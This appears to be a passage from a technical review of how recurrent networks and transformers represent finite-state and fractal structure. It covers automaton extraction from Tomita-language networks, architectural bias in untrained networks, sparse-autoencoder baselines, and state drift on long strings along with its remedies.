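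Chaotic maps do not correspond to a single language class either. Suppose a recognizer has a one-symbol alphabet, its map doubles the state and drops the whole-number part, and it accepts when the state is at least 1/2. After t symbols, it accepts exactly when binary digit t + 1 of the starting state is 1. Because the starting state is a real number with unlimited precision, its digits can encode any set of string lengths, and the recognizer can accept exactly that set. Moore proved this for the doubling map and for a chaotic quadratic map. Some of these languages are not context-sensitive, and some cannot be recognized by any computer.

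The language a recognizer accepts can depend on its parameter values as well as its architecture. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) describes a small network with one analog unit and two adjustable parameters. The network accepts a regular language for some parameter values and a language that is not even context-free for others.

### Splitting regions until the machine is deterministic

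The practical question for any particular network is whether its language is regular. Moore proved that no algorithm can answer this for every linear recognizer with integer coefficients. Blair and Pollack had already devised an empirical test, which they tried on networks with two recurrent units.

The test relies on pre-images. The pre-image of a region under a symbol is the set of states that the symbol's map sends into that region. The procedure is:

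1. Find the states that the network can reach from its starting state, and divide them into an accept region and a reject region.
2. Draw a machine with one state for each region. Draw an arrow labeled 0 from region U to region V if the map for 0 sends any state of U into V, and do the same for 1.
3. Stop if no region has two arrows with the same label. The machine is then deterministic.
4. Otherwise, split the regions along the pre-images. Two states stay together only if they were already together and each symbol sends both of them into the same region. Go back to step 2.

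If the procedure stops, the machine matches the network on every string. When the network's state is in the machine's current region, the next symbol allows only one next region, so both move to it. This holds at every step, and the last region lies wholly on the accept side or wholly on the reject side, so the machine and the network give the same answer.

The procedure never stops for the parenthesis recognizer. The accept region contains only the state 1, and its pre-image under a closing bracket contains only 1/2. The next rounds split off 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.

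A computer cannot carry out the procedure exactly on a trained network, because the regions have no simple description. Blair and Pollack therefore replaced the state space with a square lattice of points and rounded the result of each map to the nearest point. The lattice is finite, so the splitting always stops, even when the language is not regular. They ran the analysis at 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points and compared the sizes of the final machines. Similar sizes suggest a regular language, and a large increase at the higher resolution suggests a non-regular one.

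They trained one network on each of Tomita's lists, leaving out the empty string. Unlike Pollack in 1991, they traced errors back through every step and let training adjust the starting state. Every network learned to classify its list within 800 epochs. They tested for regularity every 200 epochs. For each network that became regular later, the table gives the size of its machine before and after.

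| Language | Epochs to learn the list | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Epochs to become regular | States in smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | not by 10,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | not by 10,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052, then 4 | 7,248, then 4 | 400 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 800 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123, then 3 | 39,200, then 3 | 600 | 3 |
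| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | not by 10,000 | 5 |

The finer lattice has 6.25 times as many points. In the networks that looked non-regular, the number of states grew by a factor of 2.6 to 5.5. In the network for language 5, it fell from 21 to 7, apparently because rounding on the coarse lattice had created false distinctions. This network's states looked like scattered points with no clusters, so a method that searched for clusters would have found little. The splitting procedure separates states only when the difference affects some answer, so the final seven-state machine means that the network had learned a different regular language from Tomita's, one that also fits the list.

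The procedure can also reveal facts about a network whose language is not regular. The first few machines for language 2 showed that the network rejected every string ending in 1, accepted every repetition of 10, and rejected every string ending in 110.

Blair and Pollack concluded that a language can be simple for an automaton but not for a small dynamical system. Gradient descent often first found a non-regular language that fit the list of training strings, and on three of the lists it never reached a regular one.

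### One weight update in the network for language 4

N4, the network for language 4 (strings without 000), learned its training list well before it became regular. After epoch 371, the analysis at 500 × 500 points still produced machines with up to 2,564 states. As in the parity network, one small update then changed the behavior on long strings. After this update, which moved the weights by a total distance of 0.004, the analysis stopped in three rounds with the same four-state automaton that Tomita had found by exhaustive search.

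The first round produces a machine with only an accept state and a reject state. The reject state is a trap because no later symbol can undo 000. From the accept state, a 0 sometimes leads to rejection and sometimes doesn't. The second round therefore splits off the states reached after two 0s in a row, from which one more 0 leads to rejection. The third round separates the states reached after a single 0 from those reached after a 1, which leaves no ambiguous arrows.

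Blair and Pollack stressed that their computations were strong evidence, not a formal proof. The comparison can fail because a regular language may need a finer lattice than 500 × 500 before its machine stops growing, or because a non-regular language may produce a machine that hardly grows. For example, a lattice of 200 points between 0 and 1 can separate about eight levels of nested brackets, and a lattice of 500 points can separate about nine. The test would find machines of nearly equal size and could easily miss that the parenthesis recognizer is not a finite automaton.

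N4 shows another way that rounding can mislead. Once a string contains 000, the network should keep rejecting it however many times 10 is appended. But with the weights that Blair and Pollack print for epoch 372, the state drifts toward the accept region, and after a few dozen repetitions the network accepts. At its slowest, the state moves about 0.0025 per repetition. Neighboring points on the 500 × 500 lattice are 0.004 apart, so rounding can hold the state in place. At epoch 371 the slowest movement was about twice as large, so the true transition was probably very close, but at epoch 372 the four-state machine did not yet match the network on every string.

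### Fractal belief states in transformers

Researchers have since found fractal state sets in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, and each position gathers information from earlier ones through an operation called attention. It has no state that passes through one map per symbol.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated training data from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. Each new symbol x changes the belief state η, written as a row of numbers, to

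η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result to sum to 1.

The main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each hidden state tends to persist and mostly emits its own symbol. An observer's belief state consists of the probabilities assigned to the three hidden states, which start at 1/3 each. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each symbol selects a map that updates the belief state, just as each input symbol selects a map that updates the state of a recurrent network. Applying the three maps in every possible sequence produces a fractal set of points inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

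Shai and colleagues computed this fractal in advance and then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. Its residual stream, the vector of activations that each position passes from layer to layer, had 64 dimensions. They used linear regression to look for a plane in which the activations matched the belief states, and found the fractal there. It emerged gradually during training and was still visible when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the picture collapsed to a point in the middle, so the regression alone could not have produced the shape.

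In a second process, some belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols. The transformer also represented these states differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but only weakly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Here the regression had to combine activations from all the layers.

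The fractal in Pollack's networks arose from the maps that the networks happened to learn, since Tomita's lists came from regular languages and a few states would have been enough. The Mess3 fractal instead comes from the data source, whose best possible predictor has to distinguish infinitely many belief states, whatever kind of machine it is. In line with this, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports that recurrent networks and transformers arrange their activations in largely the same geometry.

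A transformer still has to build the fractal without updating a belief state symbol by symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, traced how a one-layer transformer does this for Mess3. Attention adds up one vector for each earlier symbol, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back, 0.55 in one of their examples. A recurrent unit that multiplies its state by 0.55 and adds the vector for the new symbol would produce the same sums. These sums form an initial fractal, which the next part of the layer transforms into the belief states. For some versions of Mess3 the factor is negative, so the weights have to alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with one head performed worse on these versions, while one with two heads succeeded.

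When a source consists of several parts, the number of joint hidden states is the product of the numbers for each part. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden space. Joint beliefs about the five vary in 242 dimensions, but the trained transformer used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process.

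The 2024 experiments did not test whether the transformer uses these belief states to make its predictions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues tested this in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) for sources made of two interacting agents. They replaced the part of the activations that represented beliefs about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This closed about 98 percent of the gap between the transformer's predictions and those Bayes' rule requires. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried.

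All these networks were small and their data came from known sources, whereas nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. Thirteen groups qualified. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also qualified for a second test, in which Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed accordingly. That group, which seems to track grammatical person, had the highest score, 0.42, but a control group of randomly chosen features reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

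## What untrained networks already show

For years, researchers took clusters of states as evidence that a recurrent network had learned an automaton. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite automaton that psychologists had used to study implicit learning. After training on 60,000 strings, the network's states formed clusters that matched the automaton's nodes, and the researchers concluded that the network closely approximated the automaton.

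Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, found similar clusters in an untrained network. He drew the parameters of a two-unit simple recurrent network from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ran it on every Reber string of up to eight letters. The states formed clumps, and a cluster diagram grouped them by the last two letters of the string. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters always determine the node. For example, a final S leaves the automaton at node 1 if a T or another S came before it, and at node 5 if a P or an X did. Clusters based on two letters therefore correspond to nodes even if the network has learned nothing about the grammar.

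Several pairs of letters can lead to the same node, and a random network does not necessarily put their clusters next to each other, but an output layer can still give them the same label. Kolen called the network's clustering "a property independent of its training" and suggested that training mostly adjusts the output layer to clusters that are already there. He also fed the network random sequences of letters, most of which violated the grammar, and the resulting states covered nearly the same regions as those of the valid strings. A second-order network, with a separate random matrix for each letter, produced the same kind of clusters.

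That claim is a little too strong for the 1988 network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had published a cluster diagram of its states before training, which grouped them only by the most recent letter, so training had added something. Kolen's explanation for this was modest. Small initial weights push the states produced by different histories close together, and much of the training time goes into spreading them apart.

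### Why strings with the same ending lead to nearby states

Suppose every input map is a contraction that multiplies the distance between any two states by at most C, where C is below 1. Take two strings that begin differently but end with the same k symbols. Just before the shared ending, their states can be no farther apart than D, the diameter of the state space. The network then applies the same map to both states, which leaves them at most CD apart. The next shared symbol reduces this to C²D, and after the whole ending

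distance ≤ CᵏD

A one-unit example is the map

x′ = x/2 + a/2

where a is the input symbol, 0 or 1, and x lies between 0 and 1. Two states that receive the same symbol get the same a/2, so their difference halves. The diameter is 1, so strings that share their last three symbols end within 1/8 of each other. The ending 011 turns any earlier state x into x/8 + 3/4, which lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Starting from 0, the string 000011 leads to 0.75 and the string 111011 to about 0.859.

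However, strings with different endings can also lead to nearby states. The strings 0001 and 1110 differ even in their last symbol, but they lead to 0.5 and 0.4375, which are only 1/16 apart. A clustering program could easily put these two states in the same group.

*Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo and Hammer, shows that a simple recurrent network is guaranteed to be contractive if the largest singular value of its recurrent weight matrix W (the most that W can stretch any vector) times the steepest slope of the activation function is below 1. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so a largest singular value below 4 is enough. More than 99 percent of two-by-two matrices drawn the way Kolen drew his meet this condition. Researchers usually start training from smaller weights than his, because it is hard to reach a desired behavior from complicated initial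 dynamics.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who saw the same early organization in networks for recursive languages, named it architectural bias in 1999.

### Fractals without training

Repeating the argument for longer and longer endings of the input shows that the states are arranged as a fractal. In the one-unit example, the last symbol determines which half of the interval contains the state, the last two determine the quarter, and so on. Kolen illustrates this with three maps that each move a point in a square halfway towards a different corner. The resulting states form the Sierpinski triangle, which consists of three half-size copies of itself. Each copy contains the states that share a last symbol, and each of its three smaller copies contains those that share the last two. A state's position on the triangle therefore encodes the input in reverse order.

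Tiňo and Hammer calculated how large such sets are. If every map shrinks all distances by exactly the factor r and the copies do not overlap, the dimension is

ln h / ln(1/r)

where h is the factor by which the number of possible strings grows with each added symbol. Free binary strings have h = 2, so r = 1/3 gives the dimension of 0.63 from the previous section. If the source never produces two 1s in a row, h falls to about 1.618 and the dimension to 0.44. The logarithm of h is the entropy of the source, a measure of how varied its strings are. The maps of a real network shrink some distances more than others, so their weakest and strongest contraction give an upper and a lower bound instead of an exact value.

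To check the bounds, Tiňo and Hammer drove random five-unit networks with 10,000 symbols from an alphabet of four. The average measured dimensions fell between the average bounds. So for these networks, the dimension depends on the weights and the variety of the input, not on a task.

Pollack's networks for the Tomita languages also started as contractions. Their initial weights were small enough to keep every entry of the input maps' three-by-three matrices between −1 and 1. Such a matrix can stretch a vector at most threefold, and the logistic function, whose slope is at most 1/4, reduces this to a factor of at most 0.75. The networks' states were therefore already ordered by recent input before training, so fractal state sets found afterward do not by themselves show what training contributed.

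### Predicting from an untrained network

Kolen had treated the clusters as an artifact. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that the clusters are useful even before training, because recent symbols often help to predict the next one. A Markov model of order L predicts the next symbol from the last L symbols. With an alphabet of four symbols, a model of order 5 has 1,024 contexts, many of them too rare for reliable estimates. A variable-length Markov model uses fewer contexts by looking one symbol further back only where this changes the prediction enough.

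Tiňo and colleagues built a similar predictor from an untrained network:

1. Run the network over the training sequence with its random weights and record the state after every symbol.
2. Divide the states into up to 300 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a set of centers and adjusts the centers to fit.
3. Run the network over the sequence again and count which symbols follow the states in each cluster. Convert the counts into probabilities.
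4. On new data, keep running the network, find the cluster of its current state, and predict with that cluster's probabilities.

The predictor does not use the network's own output layer. K-means places more centers where states are dense, which is where many histories share a long ending. The predictor therefore uses more of the history there, much as a variable-length Markov model does. But k-means does not take the next symbol into account, so it sometimes separates histories that lead to the same prediction.

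Tiňo and colleagues took one dataset from a laser in a chaotic regime. They labeled each of 10,000 changes in its activity with one of four symbols, for a large or small rise or fall, and used 8,000 for training and the rest for testing. Their other dataset came from a context-free language in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in mirrored order, as in 1243. The training and test sequences each contained 1,000 of these strings. A finite window is enough for many of them, since about two-thirds have six symbols or fewer, but the longer ones require more memory.

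The networks had 16 logistic units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5, which typically gives a contraction factor of about 0.6 or less. The table lists scores on the test sequences, with the networks' scores averaged over ten runs. The score is the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

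| Predictor | Laser | Context-free language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of untrained states | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of trained states | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Best possible score | unknown | 0.477 |

On the laser sequence, the trained network scored 0.86 better than equal guessing but only 0.03 better than the clusters of untrained states. On the context-free language, it scored 0.48 better than equal guessing, 0.16 better than the untrained clusters and 0.10 better than the Markov model. The gain over the Markov model closed about 70 percent of the gap between that model and the best possible score, so the network learned something beyond recent symbols on this task. Networks with four or eight units did not reliably match the Markov model even after training.

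Only the network's weights were untrained. The predictor's clusters and their probabilities were learned from 8,000 symbols of laser data. The random network only had to keep different recent histories apart, which even hand-chosen maps can do. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, describes predictors that use the map x/2 + a/2 and variants with other contraction factors. In a large comparison, these performed almost as well as variable-length Markov models of similar size.

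### Small weights and finite windows

Hammer and Tiňo (2003) turned these observations into a theorem in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*. A definite memory machine's output depends only on the last L symbols, for some fixed L. They proved that such a machine can approximate any recurrent network with contracting input maps as closely as desired, on strings of every length.

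The proof compares two runs of the same network from the same starting state. One run reads the whole string and the other reads only its last L symbols. By the contraction argument, their final states are at most CᴸD apart. If the output layer magnifies differences between states by at most a factor κ, the outputs differ by at most κCᴸD. To keep this below an error ε, it is enough to choose

L ≥ ln(κD/ε) / ln(1/C)

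With κ and D equal to 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the window is 7 symbols long for C = 0.5, 44 for C = 0.9 and 459 for C = 0.99. A contracting network can therefore have quite a long memory, but the length of that memory has a limit that does not depend on the input.

The one-variable parity map with g = 0.95 shows why the limit on κ matters. It is a contraction for both symbols, yet with a threshold at exactly 0 it classifies strings of every length correctly. A classifier that sees only a finite window of recent symbols cannot do this, because changing one symbol before the window reverses the parity. The theorem does not apply to this threshold, which can give opposite answers for two states however close they are.

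Hammer and Tiňo also proved the converse, that contracting recurrent networks can simulate every definite memory machine. The maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 show why this is plausible. After any three symbols, the state lies in one of eight short intervals, one for each possible ending, with gaps of at least 1/27 between them, so a continuous output function can give each interval its own answer. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén argue that even random small weights almost always keep the states for different windows apart, so training a sufficiently flexible output layer is enough. In echo state networks, which are built on this idea, engineers leave a large random recurrent layer untrained and fit only a linear output layer.

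The bias also helps learning. There are only 128 binary windows of length 7, so a yes-or-no classifier with that window has at most 128 answers to learn. Hammer and Tiňo proved that, for a fixed contraction factor, enough training data makes the training error a reliable guide to the error on new strings, whatever distribution the strings come from. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee if their precision is unlimited.

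### Where the bias fails

Large weights remove the guarantee of contraction. For one logistic unit, the limit is a self-weight of 4, above which the unit can store a bit indefinitely. In larger networks, many small weights can combine to have the same effect. With random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the guarantee holds for 16 units, but with 100 units the largest singular value is typically near 5.8, and the bound on the contraction factor rises to about 1.4, too high for the theorem to guarantee contraction. Such a network may still contract, because its units rarely all operate at their steepest slope.

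Gates can have the same effect without large recurrent weights. In an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, each memory cell multiplies its old value by a forget gate f, a number between 0 and 1, before adding new input. When the gate's weights and bias are near zero, f is about 0.5 and old differences roughly halve at each step, as in the one-unit example. With f = 0.99, a difference takes 69 steps to halve, and with f = 1 it does not shrink. The designer can therefore give an untrained LSTM a short or a long memory by setting the gate's initial bias.

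The bias also helps little when the answer depends on an input arbitrarily far back. A network that solves parity with a safe margin has to stop contracting, as Pollack's did when its fixed point was replaced by a limit cycle. Tiňo and Hammer say their fractal analysis covers only the early stages of training, before bifurcations add saddle points. Those saddle points can help networks handle longer strings of context-free languages.

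### The untrained network as a baseline

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková concluded that researchers should always compare a trained network with both a variable-length Markov model and a predictor built from the same network before training. Their reasoning applies to any finding about the network's states as well as to prediction scores. If a researcher reports clusters, a fractal or an extracted automaton, repeating the analysis on the untrained network shows how much of that structure was present before training.

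How much this weakens a finding depends on the task. The Reber grammar is close to the worst case, because two letters are enough to identify the node. No finite window of input is enough to decide membership in any of the seven Tomita languages. Language 4, for example, requires remembering a 000 however long ago it occurred, so architectural bias can't account for the four-state automaton that Blair and Pollack extracted. Architectural bias is also a less likely explanation for the fractal that Shai and colleagues found in a transformer, because the fractal emerged gradually during training.

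### Random transformers and random dictionaries

The same problem has come up again in research on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for a concept the model has learned. To test this, they often have another language model describe the text on which a direction is active, then measure how well the description predicts where else that direction is active.

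Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored similarly for the trained and random versions. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and scores fell to near chance. The descriptions therefore depended on regularities in the text, but a random transformer preserved enough of these to score well.

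Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models did differ in how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the directions became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, because most directions responded to only one token or a few. This resembles Kolen's result, in which the clusters reflected the latest letters of the input, but the mechanism is different. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve, or even strengthen, sparse structure already in the word vectors, but they leave open which effect dominates.

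They also found that copies with random weights of the same size as the trained weights usually resembled the trained model more than its starting weights did. Comparing the trained model only with its starting weights can therefore overstate the effect of training. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers, by contrast, found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to pass on.

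In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each direction becomes active, and a third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing specific facts in the model's output. As in the predictors that Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková built from untrained networks, the parts fitted to data worked well with the random ones.

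Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these directions, though those three designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the data.

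## How learned automaton states drift on long strings

Recognizing a Tomita language requires a longer memory than that of a contracting network, which retains only a finite window of recent inputs. Training can provide this memory, but it can also produce a network that passes every test on short strings and fails on long ones. In such a network, the states gradually drift out of the regions that represented automaton states, which is called state drift.

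### A one-bit memory

The map x′ = tanh(gx), which kept the answer during runs of 0s in the one-unit parity network, stores one bit as the sign of x. At g = 0.95, the bit fades, as in the parity example. When g is above 1, the map has an attracting fixed point on each side of a repeller at 0. The state stays near one of these two attracting points, and the map corrects small errors.

The largest error the map can correct depends on g. At g = 2, the map sends every state above 0.441 to a value above 0.707. A state that starts above 0.441 therefore stays above it, even if errors of up to 0.266 push it down at every step. At g = 1.05, the boundary that tolerates the largest errors is 0.211. The map sends states above that boundary to values above 0.218, so they stay above it only if the errors are no larger than 0.007.

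| g | Values held | Factor applied to a small error at each step | Largest error tolerated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0.95 | none |
| 1.05 | ±0.37 | 0.91 | 0.007 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.17 | 0.266 |

Training on ten-symbol strings does little to separate the two lasting memories from the fading one, because without errors all three still have the right sign after ten steps.

### Casey's structure theorem

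Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved a general version of this for networks that perform a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that they keep giving the right answers even if small errors, such as rounding, disturb their state at every step. Such a network must mirror the minimal automaton in its state space. The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) restates the theorem as requiring a closed region for each automaton state. These regions do not overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, which leaves room for error. Every input map must send each region entirely into the region for the next automaton state.

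A network with these regions must have attractors. Suppose the automaton stays in state q when it reads the symbol a. The network's map for a then sends q's region into itself, with enough margin that errors don't push the state out. However often a repeats, the network's state stays in the region, and the set it settles on is an attractor. In experiments by Tino and colleagues, networks that matched their automata exactly always had a fixed point in such a region, near a corner of the state space.

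If the input a instead takes the automaton around a cycle of several states, the network needs an attractor that visits their regions in turn. Parity requires both kinds of attractor, with two separate ones for 0 and one that alternates between two states for 1.

The theorem does not apply to the parity unit with g = 0.95 and a threshold at exactly 0, because that unit is not robust. Casey also argued that a network with noise in its state can perform only finite-state computations, and later repaired the proof in *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998).

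### States that blur after fifteen symbols

Training on short strings often stops before the necessary attractors exist. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained second-order networks on Tomita languages 1, 4, 5 and 7 and on a simple vending machine. The networks had four or five units, and each training set had 100 to 300 strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20. To see how a network represented automaton states, they plotted the activations of two of its units against each other at every step of every string.

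In Zeng and colleagues' main example, a four-unit network learned language 4 from 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. Over 52 epochs, the network's plotted states separated into clusters, and it jumped from cluster to cluster as it read each string, much as an automaton moves between its states. The researchers then tested the same network on strings of up to 50 symbols. Beyond about 15 symbols, the states drifted from their clusters along S-shaped curves and filled the space between them, until the clusters were indistinguishable.

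The same thing happened in 14 of the 15 trained networks. (Zeng and colleagues excluded the vending machine, which accepts all long strings.) The clusters from short strings still yielded the correct automata, so extracting a correct automaton from a network does not show that the network is stable.

### How a saddle point imitates a loop

Tino and colleagues worked out how a network can hold an automaton state for a few steps without an attractor. Their automaton had four states, A to D. The symbol b moved it from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, where it stayed. The symbol a left every state unchanged but produced a different output in each. By Casey's theorem, the network's map for the symbol a needs four attractors. Their trained two-unit network had only two, for A and D, with a saddle point between them. It still reproduced its whole training set, which never required it to hold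 a state for more than five a's.

The network placed B and C close to the saddle point's stable manifold, which is the curve of states that the saddle point attracts. From there, the state moves towards the saddle point and then away from it, slowly at first. In the one-bit memory at g = 2, for example, a state that starts at 0.001 roughly doubles its distance from the repeller at each step and is still below 0.1 after six steps. If the output layer gave the strip around 0 its own answer, the network would therefore seem to have a third stable state for runs of up to six symbols. To stay in the strip for one more step, the state has to start half as far from the repeller.

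B and C lay on opposite sides of the curve. In a long run of a's, the state that stood for B drifted to D's attractor, and the state for C drifted to A's. For part of training, the map for a had a third attractor, but it merged with a saddle point and both disappeared.

To display such failures, Tino and colleagues devised the state degradation diagram:

1. Bring the network to an automaton state with the shortest string that leads there.
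2. Add a run of a's, which should leave that automaton state unchanged.
3. Continue with short test strings whose outputs distinguish the automaton's states.
4. If the outputs match a different automaton state, draw an arrow from the original state to that one. Repeat with longer runs.

The two-unit network's diagram has arrows from B to D and from C to A, whereas the diagram of a network that matches its automaton exactly has none. A three-unit network trained on the same automaton developed all four attractors and generalized correctly.

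A harder automaton had seven states, each with a loop on the symbol *a*. After training, only three of these loops had attractors. The other four states degraded, and two of them ended at a fourth attractor that did not represent any automaton state, even on short strings.

### Rounding, clustering, large weights and noise

The most direct remedy is to round the state at every step. Zeng and colleagues first tried rounding only after training, but the network's accuracy on its own training set fell from 100 to 85 percent because the clusters had not formed at the rounded values. They then rounded during training as well, setting each value the network fed back to 0.8 if it was at least 0.5 and to 0.2 otherwise. A four-unit network of this kind has at most 16 states, so it is a finite automaton and cannot drift. The network for language 4 used six states, and its automaton reduced to the four-state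 minimum.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, therefore used a "pseudo-gradient", which is computed with the slope of a smooth sigmoid while the network still feeds back the rounded value. In the conference paper's experiments, training took 30 percent more epochs on average. Rounding guarantees stable states, but the network can still learn the wrong automaton.

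Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, objected that rounding makes the training error jump at some weights and stay flat between them. In their system, DOLCE, the network learned where its discrete states should be. DOLCE treated each observed state as one of a finite set of true states plus some noise, and replaced it with an average of the true states, weighted by their probabilities. The assumed noise shrank as the training error fell, and the average approached a single true state. Training started with more true states than necessary, and a penalty favored solutions that used fewer.

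Das and Mozer compared two versions of DOLCE with three alternatives, which were an ordinary network, rounding during training, and clustering after training. They ran each method ten times on every Tomita language and tested it on 3,000 new strings. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the alternatives, but Das and Mozer measured errors on new strings in general and did not separate out very long ones. DOLCE also has more parameters to adjust, and they had to restart it whenever the training error failed to reach zero.

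Omlin and Giles showed that a network can keep automaton states distinct on strings of any length, without rounding, if its weights are large enough. Their construction has one unit for each automaton state and one more for the answer. The unit for the current state should be near 1 and the others near 0. If a symbol takes the automaton from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is H. If the symbol takes the automaton out of state j, unit j's weight to itself is −H, which switches it off. Every unit has a bias of −H/2.

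Units that should be at 0 are always slightly above it, and this leakage can add up when many of them feed the same unit. Suppose there are 100 states, H is 17 and every low unit is below 0.0005. The low units then add at most 17 × 100 × 0.0005 = 0.85 to the input of a unit that should stay low. With the bias of −8.5, its total input is at most −7.65, which gives a value below 0.00048. The low units therefore stay below 0.0005 after this step and, by the same argument, after every later one. A similar calculation shows that the unit for the current state stays above 0.999.

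Omlin and Giles built such a network from a random 100-state automaton and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. It made no errors when H exceeded 6.3. In a 1994 technical report, they calculated that H = 10.4 would guarantee no errors on strings of any length. But the calculation allowed the total input to a low unit to reach 0.5, where the unit's value is already 0.62.

The construction's main drawback is that it requires knowing the automaton in advance. Omlin and Giles did not claim that training could find such a network, though they had used the same method to insert known transitions before training, which shortened training. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes Šíma's (1997) broader result that sigmoid networks can stably imitate any recurrent network of threshold units.

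Noise during training can push an ordinary network towards a similar solution. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise to the total input of each unit in simple recurrent networks with 20 tanh units. Noise of ±0.5 moves a unit's output by ±0.46 when its input is near 0, but when the input is near 3, the output stays between 0.987 and 0.998. Training therefore favors large inputs, which saturate the units. A weight penalty silenced units the task did not need, and the noise did not disturb these because it was proportional to a unit's previous activation.

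Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network for Tomita language 3 used four of its 20 units. Its states formed eight tight clusters, which reduced to the five-state minimal automaton. When the researchers pushed the states out of these clusters, the states returned within a few steps. Twenty networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols kept 100 percent accuracy on strings of a million symbols. An LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on the same language, and much earlier on one that requires remembering the first symbol. The researchers give no proof of these results. Some of their experiments worked better when the noise increased gradually during training.

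### Holding a bit and passing a gradient

All these remedies strongly shrink errors in the state, which makes training harder because the gradient shrinks too. Backpropagation through time multiplies the slopes of all the steps between an input and the final error. In the one-bit memory at g = 2, the slope near the attractor is 0.17, so only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the gradient remains after 20 steps. At g = 1.05, about 14 percent remains, but that memory tolerates errors of only 0.007. Rounding stores the state almost perfectly but has no true gradient.

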